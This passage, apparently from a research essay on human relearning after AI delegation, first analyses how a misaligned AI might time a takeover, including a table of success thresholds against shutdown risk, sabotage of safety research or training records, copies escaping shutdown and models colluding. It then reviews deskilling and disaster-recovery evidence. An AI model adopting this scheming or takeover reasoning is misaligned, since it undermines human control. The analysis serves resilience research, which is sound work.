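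Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism they call "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a task, firms have less reason to train anyone to do it and individuals have less reason to learn it. Human skill therefore starts to decline before AI can do the task, which makes automation even more attractive. If this is right, the time needed to relearn a task can start to grow years before anyone delegates it to AI, as trainees stop arriving and teachers retire.

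An AI that wanted control could gain much of it under these conditions by doing its job well. Christiano describes how this might end without any open catastrophe. Military leaders give an order, and the automated institutions beneath them ignore it. The leaders try to respond, but their response depends on the same institutions. There would then be no relearning window, because the leaders could not carry out a decision to take the work back.

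This forecast is not extrapolated from a trend. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation. Their case depends on AI being different from earlier automation because it could replace people at nearly all mental work and leave them without more complex jobs to move into.

Waiting also has disadvantages for a misaligned AI. Redwood Research argues that an early schemer should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. It could still benefit from a successor's victory if the successor shared its goals, rewarded it for its help, or came from a training process it had influenced. All three are doubtful. To influence a successor's goals, for example, the schemer would have to instill them in secret, when the developer had failed to instill the intended goals in the schemer itself. A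 model that will be replaced within a year would gain little from a decline in human skill that takes twenty years.

The early schemer might not attack, however. Redwood Research defines it as a system with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In the story that opens the proposal, such a system finds security flaws in its data centre but never uses them to seize control, because none gives it a good enough chance of success to justify the risk of getting caught. It sabotages safety research instead. This suggests that a weak misaligned AI would be more likely to spoil the training materials or records people need for relearning than to stage a disaster.

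Whether a stronger AI benefits from waiting depends on how quickly its chance of success improves. Saklakov's model leaves this out by fixing that chance at 100%, but it is easy to extend. Suppose that trying to seize control carries no penalty apart from the period it takes up, has an 80% chance of success now, and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. With w = 0.99 as before, waiting one more period is better than acting now only if the chance of success next period is above the level shown.

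| Chance of shutdown per period | Chance of success needed next period |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80.6% |
| 5% | 84.0% |
| 10% | 88.7% |
| 20% | 99.7% |

A slow loss of human skill might plausibly improve the AI's chances by about half a percentage point per period. That gain is nearly enough to justify waiting when the risk of shutdown is 1%, but far too small when the risk is 10%. A misaligned AI therefore has much more reason to wait while people trust it than after they start preparing to do without it. Axelrod and Iliev's model of cyber conflict supports this conclusion, since it favors early use of a means of attack that may soon stop working.

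### Holding back because people are useful

An AI that needs people to keep it running harms itself by harming them. Mohseni measures this need with an independence parameter, θ. People receive a share x of all resources and the AI gets the rest. An AI that cares only about its own goal produces

G(x) = κ(1 − x) if x is at least x̄

G(x) = θκ(1 − x) if x is less than x̄

Here κ is the AI's capability (its output per unit of resources), x̄ is the smallest share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure, and θ is the fraction of its output the AI would keep without people's cooperation, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). An AI with θ = 0.3 would lose 70% of its output without that cooperation, so it would give up any share of the resources less than 70% to keep people cooperating.

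The share people need to be as well off as they were before AI, x_h, may be larger than x̄. Mohseni proves that an uncaring AI and people can both gain from cooperating only if θ is below 1 minus the larger of x̄ and x_h. In the paper's worked version, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, x_h is one fifth. Cooperation can then leave people better off than before AI only if θ is below 0.8, and that limit is lower if x̄ is above one fifth. The condition does not include κ, so a much more capable AI is equally restrained if it is equally dependent. However, Mohseni expects independence to grow with capability, as AI learns to do all human work and robots take over the supply chain for computing.

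Human skill could affect the bargain even if nobody attacks. In Mohseni's model, people would lose some fraction of their earlier welfare if bargaining failed, and the share they can obtain never rises as that fraction grows. People who have forgotten how to run hospitals and power grids would presumably lose more if bargaining failed. If so, relearning those skills could get them better terms as well as make them harder to hurt.

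The economist Henry Thompson makes a case for restraint even in an AI that no government could punish. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares it to a ruler who takes a regular tax because taking everything would leave nobody with a reason to produce. Let S be what the AI gets in the first period by taking everything, s what it gets in each later period if it does so, and T what it gets each period from a moderate tax. It prefers the tax if

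w(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, with S = 10, s = 1 and T = 4, the AI settles for the tax if its discount factor is at least two thirds. Thompson finds a similar condition when people can move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less.

Thompson and Saklakov disagree about whether patience makes an AI dangerous. In Saklakov's model, the dangerous AIs are those that care about the distant future. An impatient AI (w = 0.5) doesn't seize control even if it faces a 50% risk of shutdown and would lose nothing by doing so. In Thompson's model, patience restrains AIs, so training them to care only about the short term could backfire. The models differ in what people can do. Saklakov's humans can switch the AI off but produce nothing it would miss, while Thompson's produce something it wants but can't stop it. Real people might be able to switch an AI off and also produce something it wants, and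 delegating work to it probably makes them both less of a threat and less useful to it.

The restraint Thompson describes also disappears if the AI can replace human work. In the example, if machines made up enough of the lost output to raise s from 1 to 4, the tax would not be worthwhile however patient the AI was. Thompson replies that even a superior AI could gain by leaving people the tasks least worth its own time. Mohseni accepts that people may still add to production this way, but points out that this protects them only if what they add is worth more than the share they need.

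Another reason to hold back applies to AIs that do not plan. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes AI systems that spread or die out according to how well they reproduce. Copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure or a coordinated shutdown can hit them all at once, and people then decide which to restore. Helping people reduces a system's reproduction in normal times, but it improves the system's chance of being restored if people mainly restore the systems that helped them.

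Suppose a shared failure occurs in 2% of training cycles and helping uses 10% of a system's resources. If people can always tell which systems helped, and the systems cannot restore themselves, selection favours a type that helps 20% of the time. If people restore a helpful system 95% of the time and an unhelpful one 5% of the time, the figure drops to about 15%. Even if people judge perfectly, helping disappears once systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can restore them.

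That last threshold is a ratio, so it also depends on human skill. If systems can restore themselves 12% as well as people can, some helping continues. If the people who repair data centres then lose half their skill, the ratio rises to 24% and helping stops, even though the AI has not improved. Lo and Zhao do not model skill loss, but their result suggests that maintaining these skills would help to keep AI systems cooperative. Under their assumptions, systems that cannot restore themselves can't drive the human population to zero, because as the population shrinks, the systems recover less well from their own failures and do less harm.

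A misaligned AI's dependence on people protects some skills more than others. If it relies on people for electricity, it has a reason to want competent electricians, but that reason doesn't extend to auditors or to pharmacists who can tell when it has influenced a prescription. It could therefore refrain from attacking people and still interfere with the relearning that would let them check its work.

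### When the speed of relearning could matter

The most serious objection to worrying about an opponent during relearning comes from two extreme cases. If people have completely shut the AI off, they have no opponent. If the AI is overwhelmingly stronger than they are, it hardly matters whether nurses take three months or a year to relearn how to check drug doses. Goldstein makes the related point about war that much weaker AIs pose little risk, and that models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is so much stronger that the conflict resembles people stepping on anthills.

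The objection is correct about both extremes, and a simple formula shows what is left between them. Let a be the probability that a misaligned AI can still act after people begin taking work back. Let u be the probability that it then causes a disaster if people are unready, and v the probability that it does so if they are ready. The danger added by unreadiness is

a(u − v)

This is zero if the AI is certainly off, because a = 0. It is also close to zero if the AI would win anyway, as with u = 0.99 and v = 0.98. With a = 0.3, u = 0.6 and v = 0.2, it is 12 percentage points. These values are invented, and nobody has estimated real ones. The relearning window matters to the extent that cases like the last one occur.

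A partial shutdown is perhaps the most ordinary of them. A hospital might stop using an AI to check doses but keep using it for purchasing and staff rotas. Organisations would often have little choice, because they can't retrain everyone at once, and a firm that switched everything off might lose customers to competitors. Long relearning windows could make partial shutdowns more common, since people must leave some of the AI running until they can replace it. Partial shutdowns would be rarer if organisations bought critical services from separate suppliers, or kept enough practised staff to drop a system all at once.

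People might also miss some copies, on outside machines or with another customer. Developers already run very many copies, and Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report of about 10,000 agents working at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. How often copies would survive depends on how well developers guard the model's weights and how much computing power a copy needs. A model that runs only on a few large, closely watched clusters would be hard to hide, but one that runs on ordinary hardware would be much harder to eliminate, and anyone who had downloaded it could restart it.

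In other cases several AI systems remain, but it is hard to know which of them are also misaligned. An organisation that drops one AI will be tempted to replace it with another while its staff retrain. If the two were trained similarly, the replacement may have the same hidden goals. Redwood Research suggests changing major elements of training, such as the data, between generations, so that misaligned AIs are less likely to agree with one another. AIs with different goals could be useful, since one might expose another's interference. Mohseni warns, however, that copies of one model, or several models run by one developer, may act as a single party.

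Finally, an AI might be able to corrupt records or shut down a payment system but still need people to build power stations and make chips. Speed of relearning probably matters most in this case. The AI could seriously harm people who are unready but could not easily defeat them permanently, so those who recover quickly would have a good chance of regaining control. People still do much of this physical work, though capable robots would make this case less common. Mohseni advises tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still depends on people.

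All of these cases also require AI to stay in the middle range for long enough. Goldstein calls that range wide, but he means wide in capability, and AI could still cross it quickly. Redwood Research expects a misaligned AI's prospects to improve drastically once it can automate all of AI research. If AI went from manageable to overwhelming within a year, an organisation that needed fifteen months to relearn its work would not finish in time.

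Very fast progress would also leave people less time to lose their skills. Christiano notes that faster progress makes broad deployment of AI less likely, and without broad deployment people would have fewer delegated tasks to take back. The relearning window is therefore most likely to matter if AI is widely used for years, long enough for people to get out of practice, but stays weak enough that practised people could still resist it.

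## Studies of how people lose and regain skills

Researchers know something about how much skill people lose when they rely on AI, but very little about how long it takes to regain. Recent studies in medicine and education measure how well people perform without AI after a period of using it, but none of the studies described here follows people until they recover. The evidence on relearning comes mainly from older research on memory and from the Finnish firm that dropped its accounting software.

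### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

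*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compares 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

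The drop may have causes other than lost skill. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could significantly affect how much they found.

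It is also puzzling that doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. Either their skill fell by more than the AI added, or something else changed, such as the mix of patients. When doctors worked without AI, the number of advanced adenomas they found (those closest to becoming cancer) stayed at about 0.06 per examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the Polish finding a "signal", its label for results that rest on a single study or on a design open to confounding.

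Even if the doctors did lose skill, the study can't show how quickly they would have regained it, because they kept using the AI on other days throughout.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that is more relevant to the question. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

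| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, mostly because three of the seven, all with low detection rates, did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of examinations before AI and 38.8% after it.

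The trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a detection rate after AI of about 23% to 31%. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed a loss confined to the smallest ones. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their last-phase examinations came on average 17 months after their first-phase ones, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss.

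Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the relearning window for this skill is short. But the trial did not measure how long any recovery took. It averaged each doctor's results over the entire last phase, in which most doctors did 80 or more examinations, so two bad weeks at the start would barely change the average. The result is equally consistent with a brief loss followed by recovery and with no loss at all.

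Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a reassuring signal. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

All of these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves, steering the camera and looking at the bowel wall while the AI drew boxes on the screen. Delegating the whole procedure to an AI could cause larger and longer-lasting losses of skill.

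### Practising with an AI that gives the answers

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested nearly 1,000 high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish school in autumn 2023. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third with a version that gave hints but not answers.

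KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than a textbook group, and students who used a tutor version of it solved 127% more. When all three groups then took a test without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

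The students in this trial were still learning the topics, and those with the ordinary chatbot probably gained less from practice than their classmates did. That makes the 17% closer to never-skilling than to skill decay. The trial doesn't show how much extra practice they would have needed to catch up. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) is a much larger study, based on millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. It argues that generative AI cut both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. The study is observational and, like the trial, concerns people who are learning something for the first time.

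*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%.

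That gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and the chatbot's help could get weak participants past this filter who would otherwise have failed it. The second experiment fixed this flaw by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%) but remained statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

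How people used the chatbot seems to have affected how well they later worked without it. In the second experiment, 61% of the participants who had it said they mostly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the later difference may partly reflect other differences between the people in each group.

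Fifteen minutes is too short for people to forget how to subtract fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the chatbot made unaided work feel slow and deprived people of practice that would have shown them what they could do. Participants who lost the chatbot also skipped more problems, at a rate of 20% against 11% in the first experiment and 8% against 1% in the third. The difference in the second, 10% against 7%, could easily be due to chance.

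Giving up matters for the relearning window because people relearn by practising. The finding also fits the re-entry barrier that Margondai and colleagues describe, in which people become reluctant to work without AI. But Liu and colleagues paid participants the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and a nurse with a patient waiting has stronger reasons to persist. The researchers also tested people immediately after removing the chatbot and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, so it might wear off after a dozen problems.

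### How quickly old skills come back

Savings, the quick return of things once learned, is one of the oldest findings in experimental psychology. Hermann Ebbinghaus reported it in *Über das Gedächtnis* (1885), after memorising lists of meaningless syllables, waiting, and then learning them again. He measured savings as

(time to learn first − time to relearn) / time to learn first

Ebbinghaus needed about 34% less time to relearn a list after a day, but only about 21% less after a month. At 21%, a list that first took 20 minutes to learn would take about 16 minutes to relearn. Most of the loss came early, and the rate of forgetting then slowed to almost nothing, which suggests that a second year out of practice does less damage than the first.

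Ebbinghaus tested only himself, on meaningless material he had barely learned. Professional skills should last longer. In *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on the Spanish they had learned at school up to fifty years earlier. Their knowledge declined for three to six years and then stayed roughly level for decades. Someone who has not done a job for ten years may therefore retain considerable skill, but Bahrick measured what people remembered, not how long they would take to become fluent again.

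The best-known review of skill decay, *Factors that influence skill decay and retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), combined 189 results from 53 articles. People tested within a day of training had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations, which puts the average person below about 92% of people who had just finished training. People lost more skill at mental tasks and tasks that demanded accuracy than at physical tasks and tasks that demanded speed. This is discouraging for work such as checking drug doses, which is mental and has to be accurate. However, many of the studies covered people who had only recently learned a task, and experienced people may keep more of their skill.

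Airline flying has been heavily automated for decades. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 experienced airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016), by contrast, concludes that automation erodes fine motor skills too.

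A short demonstration of manual work could therefore mislead an organisation that wants to know whether it can do without its AI, because staff may perform the steps correctly and still miss unusual cases.

The Finnish firm studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues is the only workplace example in this section of people relearning a task. The only figure for time is the two years in which a step went undone. Much of that delay came before any relearning, because nobody realised that the step existed, so the figure does not measure how hard the step was to learn. Savings can shorten the time people spend practising, but not the time they take to notice that a task is missing. An organisation could reduce this delay with little effort by keeping a list of everything its AI does.

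### Recovery times from a model

Park and colleagues do give figures for recovery, but the figures come from a simulation. Their first equation, introduced earlier, describes how human capability (H) rises with practice and falls with delegation (D). A second equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. The constant γ sets how readily people delegate when the AI is better than they are, and δ sets how much they copy others who delegate. As long as K is below 1, people end up in one of two stable states, depending on where they start. They either keep full capability and delegate nothing, or lose all capability and delegate everything.

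Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people with some random variation, and found a threshold at a K of about 0.85. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Capability collapses before K reaches 1 because the random variation occasionally pushes someone into the range from which they slide towards dependence.

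To relate K to real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four professional and academic tests by human experts' scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 on this measure in March 2023, and later models scored well above that. These results don't mean that professional skill has been collapsing since 2023, because scoring well on a bar exam is different from being able to take over a lawyer's work. Park and colleagues also say that existing evidence supports their rates of skill decay but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

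The evidence for those rates is also thin. For each of four skills, Park and colleagues took one reported decline and worked out the constant rate of forgetting that would produce it:

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

| Skill | Decline | Period of use | Forgetting rate (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
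| Finding one's way | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

The formula has one adjustable number for each skill and only one observation to fit it to, so it would fit any data perfectly. The declines also measure different things. The mathematics figure is the gap between two groups of learners, so it may not involve any forgetting. The flying figure, 38%, is the share of pilots who failed a test, but it is used in the model as the average loss of skill. If the pass mark is strict, a small loss of skill could make many pilots fail.

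The table doesn't show how fast people relearn. Park and colleagues set the learning rate (α) to 1 when they estimated these four forgetting rates, and to 0.05 in their main simulations. Their one estimate of α, 0.013, came from mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But those scores are from the international PISA tests, which test a new group of 15-year-olds each time, so they can't show how fast anyone relearns a skill.

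Recovery in the model depends on ε, the constant that lets people with no skill start learning. With ε at 0.25, which Park and colleagues associate with an individual's lingering memory, recovery takes 28.0 time units. With ε at 0.01, which they associate with an institution that has lost a skill, it takes 77.8. They appear to mean recovery from 1% to 50% of full capability, because their first equation gives almost exactly these times if α is 0.05 and nobody delegates. Most jobs would require more than half of full capability. By the same equation, reaching 80% would take about 48 time units with ε at 0.25 and about 105 with ε at 0.01.

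These units have no fixed length in weeks or months, because nobody has measured how much a relearning person improves in one of them. If α is 0.05 per week, the two recovery times are about six months and a year and a half. If it is 0.05 per month, they are more than two years and more than six. The model supports only the comparison that recovery takes almost three times as long when little remains to build on, and even this depends on the assumed shape of the learning curve.

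Park and colleagues also say that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their equations don't support this if people stop using the AI. In the main simulations β is 0.03, and at that rate a fully delegated skill takes about 153 time units to fall from 100% to 1%. With ε at 0.01, recovery from 1% to 90% takes about 121. If the fall took ten years, the recovery would take about eight, which is still a very long time for a hospital to go without its pharmacists.

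In Bastani and colleagues' trial, students with the hint-giving tutor scored about as well as the control group on the only test. The trial has been cited as early support for an account of recovery, on the grounds that these students "recovered fully", but it contained no recovery, since there is no sign that they had ever fallen behind.

The model's results on regular practice are more useful. With K at 0.9, average capability settles at 0.159 if people always delegate as they like, and at 0.305 if they have to work without AI one day in five. By the first equation, the practice days would shorten the window by roughly a quarter, cutting the time needed to get back to 80% from about 59 units to about 43. Even with practice days, people would settle far below full capability.

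A second model, in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), uses different equations, in which people learn from their errors and delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them. It also has two stable outcomes, one with high skill and one with low. But if the level of delegation is fixed from outside, only one outcome remains, and if it is fixed at zero, everyone with any skill left eventually recovers completely. In both models, then, people can get stuck at low skill because they are free to go back to the AI. A firm that switches its AI off but lets staff consult another one could stay stuck in the same way.

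The two models give different estimates of how much remaining skill speeds up relearning. In Park and colleagues' equation, someone who kept half of their skill takes about a third as long to get back to 80% as someone who kept a twentieth. In Huang and Vishnoi's, they take more than half as long, because people who make fewer errors have less to learn from and the last stretch is slow for everyone. Neither paper has data on relearning that could show which curve is more accurate.

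### Whole professions, missing teachers and interference

The people in these studies could get help from others who still had the skill. Liu and colleagues' participants saw the correct solution whenever they gave a wrong answer. The Norwegian doctors had many practised colleagues in their country, and the Finnish accountants took courses and hired consultants. If a whole profession had delegated its work, such help would be scarce, and the time an individual needs to relearn a skill would be a poor guide to the time the profession needs.

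An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose retraining takes six months and everyone who finishes can immediately teach one other person. If 10% of a profession is still in practice, the share doubles every six months and everyone is ready after two years. If only 1% is still in practice, it takes three and a half years. If each teacher can take five people at a time, these times fall to one year and a year and a half. Since each person takes six months to retrain in every case, the differences come entirely from the supply of teachers, which none of these studies varied. Countries that lost many trained people in war offer some evidence on its effect.

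People relearning a skill also need to find out when they are wrong. Even in normal times, a colonoscopist gets only half of this feedback, because a laboratory examines the polyps that the doctor removes but nobody reports the ones left behind. The records of an AI that did the work for years may be a poor substitute for a teacher. Frimpong warns of "data debris", errors that a withdrawn system leaves in an organisation's records and that people later treat as fact when they make decisions. People who practised on such records could learn to repeat the AI's mistakes quickly and confidently.

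Finally, nobody in these studies was trying to stop anyone from learning. The chatbot in Liu and colleagues' experiments had the right answers because the researchers had supplied them, and Ebbinghaus could trust his own lists. A misaligned AI that still had access to training materials could alter the answers, and one that still set work schedules could assign the best teachers to other tasks. Researchers could safely test a mild version of this by letting people rely on an AI for some weeks, taking it away, and giving half of them practice materials in which one answer in ten is wrong. The extra time this half needed to reach a set standard would be a first measurement of how much interference slows relearning.

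## Recovery after natural disasters

Disasters have forced many places to rebuild a skilled service, and some recorded how long it took. They were mostly recovering people, hospital beds or income. A surgeon who flees a flood can still operate, so the city has to bring that surgeon back or recruit another, but nobody has to relearn surgery. These recovery times are therefore weak evidence of how fast people regain lost skills. They are better evidence of how fast an organisation can find enough skilled people, which is also part of the relearning window.

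### New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans. By June 2006, the city had 140 primary care doctors, down from 617, and 22 psychiatrists, down from 196, according to American Medical News (2006). MDedge's *New Orleans Health System Recovery Is Slow* reported that about half of the wider area's 3,000 doctors had returned by mid-2006.

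A planner could put the recovery time for hospital care after Hurricane Katrina at eight months or at more than five years, depending on what they count. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that New Orleans had about 80% fewer staffed beds in February 2006 than before the storm. GAO's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) reports that in April, hospital officials across greater New Orleans said they had enough staffed beds for every kind of inpatient care except psychiatric, though their area included the suburbs and many patients had left. A year later, Orleans Parish had 635 acute-care beds, down from 2,269, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In New Orleans, at least this doctor is in*. The City of New Orleans counted 2,250 staffed beds in the metropolitan area in about August 2008, compared with 4,000 before the storm. After five years, American Medical News (2010) found that nearly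 three-quarters of the area's hospitals were open.

Figures per head are especially misleading when the population has shrunk, as it had in New Orleans. KFF Health News' *Journal Series Shows New Orleans' Health Care System Recovering* reports that the region had 239 doctors per 100,000 people in 2005 and 256 in 2007, which looks like a full recovery within two years. If the population had fallen by a quarter, say, those figures would mean about 20% fewer doctors.

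*Long-term healthcare provider availability following large-scale hurricanes* (Bell, Klasa and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 affected Louisiana parishes with 36 counties in other states. Between 2004 and 2010, the number of surgeons per 10,000 people in the affected parishes fell from 4.0 to 2.3, and the number of medical specialists fell from 12.3 to 8.4. Both numbers rose slightly in the comparison counties. The result for primary care is weaker. Bell and colleagues estimate a loss of 4.4 doctors per 10,000 people, but the number in the affected parishes only fell from 6.3 to 5.7. Most of the estimated loss comes from a rise in the comparison counties, from 6.5 to 10.4, and a 2007 change in how the government identified doctors may explain part of that rise.

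When Bell and colleagues used other Louisiana parishes for comparison, they found no significant change for any group. They think this is because the storm affected the whole state, though it could also mean that something other than the flooding kept doctors away from Louisiana.

None of these sources measures competence, but there is little reason to think the doctors had lost any. Many displaced psychiatrists took jobs elsewhere because they had no secure funding to return, according to *Health Care Infrastructure Post-Katrina*. Their skills were lost to the city but not to the country. Students at the city's two medical schools also continued their training elsewhere. UNC School of Public Health's *HPAA Professor Provides Displaced Physician Data about Recent Hurricanes* puts their number at about 1,300. By 2010 both schools had more students than before the storm.

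### Hospitals near Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling system of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and explosions followed over the next three weeks. *Hospital Staff Shortage after the 2011 Triple Disaster in Fukushima, Japan* (Ochi, Tsubokura and colleagues, 2016) tracked staff numbers at seven hospitals between 24 and 45 km from the plant, none of which had suffered catastrophic damage. By 1 April only 47% of staff were at work. Staff left because they feared radiation, often for their children's sake, and because food and fuel had stopped arriving.

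| Staff | At work, 1 April 2011 | September 2012 | Share of the loss made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 58% | 106% | 114% |
| Nurses | 48% | 85% | 71% |
| Other clinical staff | 57% | 87% | 70% |
| Clerks | 38% | 79% | 66% |

The middle columns show percentages of the numbers before the disaster. After eighteen months the hospitals had 85% of their former staff overall, and each employee was handling 18% more outpatients than before.

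Doctors were the only group whose numbers recovered fully, mainly because young doctors moved in from other parts of Japan, some to practise or study disaster medicine. Few nurses or other clinical staff came from outside. This is about the closest the record comes to comparing recovery with and without outside recruits, but the groups differed in other ways. Most nurses and clerks were women, for example, and Ochi and colleagues suggest that mothers of small children were especially likely to leave.

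Hiring rules and shame, rather than fear or a lack of skill, caused some of the delays. Two private hospitals hired staff who had fled the evacuation zone, but a public hospital could not because it had to follow the usual hiring procedures. Shame kept some people away. Elsewhere in Fukushima, a supervisor told one doctor that anyone who abandoned their patients could never come back. An organisation taking work back from an AI could meet similar obstacles if it needed to rehire people it had let go.

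### National income after cyclones

Individual cases can't show whether recovery is normal. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, reconstructed every country's exposure to some 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008. They compared each country's growth before and after storms, which works because the year a storm hits is largely random. They found no recovery within twenty years. Two decades after a storm at the 90th percentile of severity, income per head was 7.4% below its earlier trend, a loss of about 3.7 years of growth.

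The loss is easy to miss because it builds up over fifteen years. If an economy that normally grows by 2% a year grows by 1.5% instead, it passes its old level within a year and seems to have recovered, but after fifteen years it is about 7% smaller than it would have been. Recovery of skills could be misjudged in the same way, because staff who get back to the standard of ten years ago may still fall short of what the job now requires.

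Other researchers have since disputed how general this result is. *The Local Economic Impact of Natural Disasters* (Roth Tran and Wilson, 2024) studied US counties from 1980 to 2017 and found that income per head was 0.5% above trend eight years after a disaster that triggered federal aid. Hurricanes and tornadoes accounted for most of the gain. Part of it probably came from better-paid people moving in, so a county's recovery doesn't show that its original residents recovered. For the region within 600 miles, the effect was close to zero, though the estimate is imprecise.

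Bakkensen and Barrage (2026), in *Climate Shocks, Cyclones and Economic Growth*, combined estimates of cyclone damage with a growth model of forty vulnerable countries. They concluded that changes in cyclone risk have negative but mostly modest effects on growth. Near-term losses are less disputed. Nguyen, Raissi and colleagues (2026), in *The Growth Effects of Natural Disasters*, used data on 196 countries and found that output was often still below trend two years after a disaster, but they looked no further ahead. It is still unclear whether countries usually recover within twenty years. These studies all measure income, so they cannot settle how fast people regain a skill.

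### Why the times could be wrong for relearning

Outside help is the main reason to think that these times are too short. The doctors who practised around New Orleans were less than 0.5% of all American doctors, so the rest of the country could have replaced all of them with little loss. The federal government gave Louisiana $39.2 million to recruit and retain medical staff, according to KFF Health News. After Japan's 2011 earthquake, about 1,800 members of medical assistance teams went into the disaster area, and Ochi and colleagues think even that was far too few.

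Aid seems to make a large difference. Roth Tran and Wilson contrast their results with an earlier study of US disasters between 1940 and 2010, which found more poverty and more people moving away. Most of those disasters came before Congress expanded federal aid in 1988. Other things also changed over those decades, so aid may not explain the whole difference.

A single hospital that took a task back from AI could borrow practised staff from elsewhere, just as New Orleans could recruit from Houston. A whole profession would have to wait for people to relearn the task, and the disaster records contain almost nothing about relearning.

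The worst cases may also be missing from the records. The district that Ochi and colleagues studied had twelve hospitals before the disaster. They left out two that the tsunami had wrecked and three inside the no-entry zone. If those five were of average size and none had reopened by September 2012, the district had about 50% of its former hospital staff, not 85%. Bell and colleagues had to drop 2006, the first full year after Katrina, because so many people had left that the number of doctors per head was misleading. Hsiang and Jina point out that the quality of countries' own disaster reports depends on their politics and wealth, so they used weather data instead. Nobody has done the equivalent for organisations that lost a skill, and those that failed because they lost one would probably be missing from any published recovery times.

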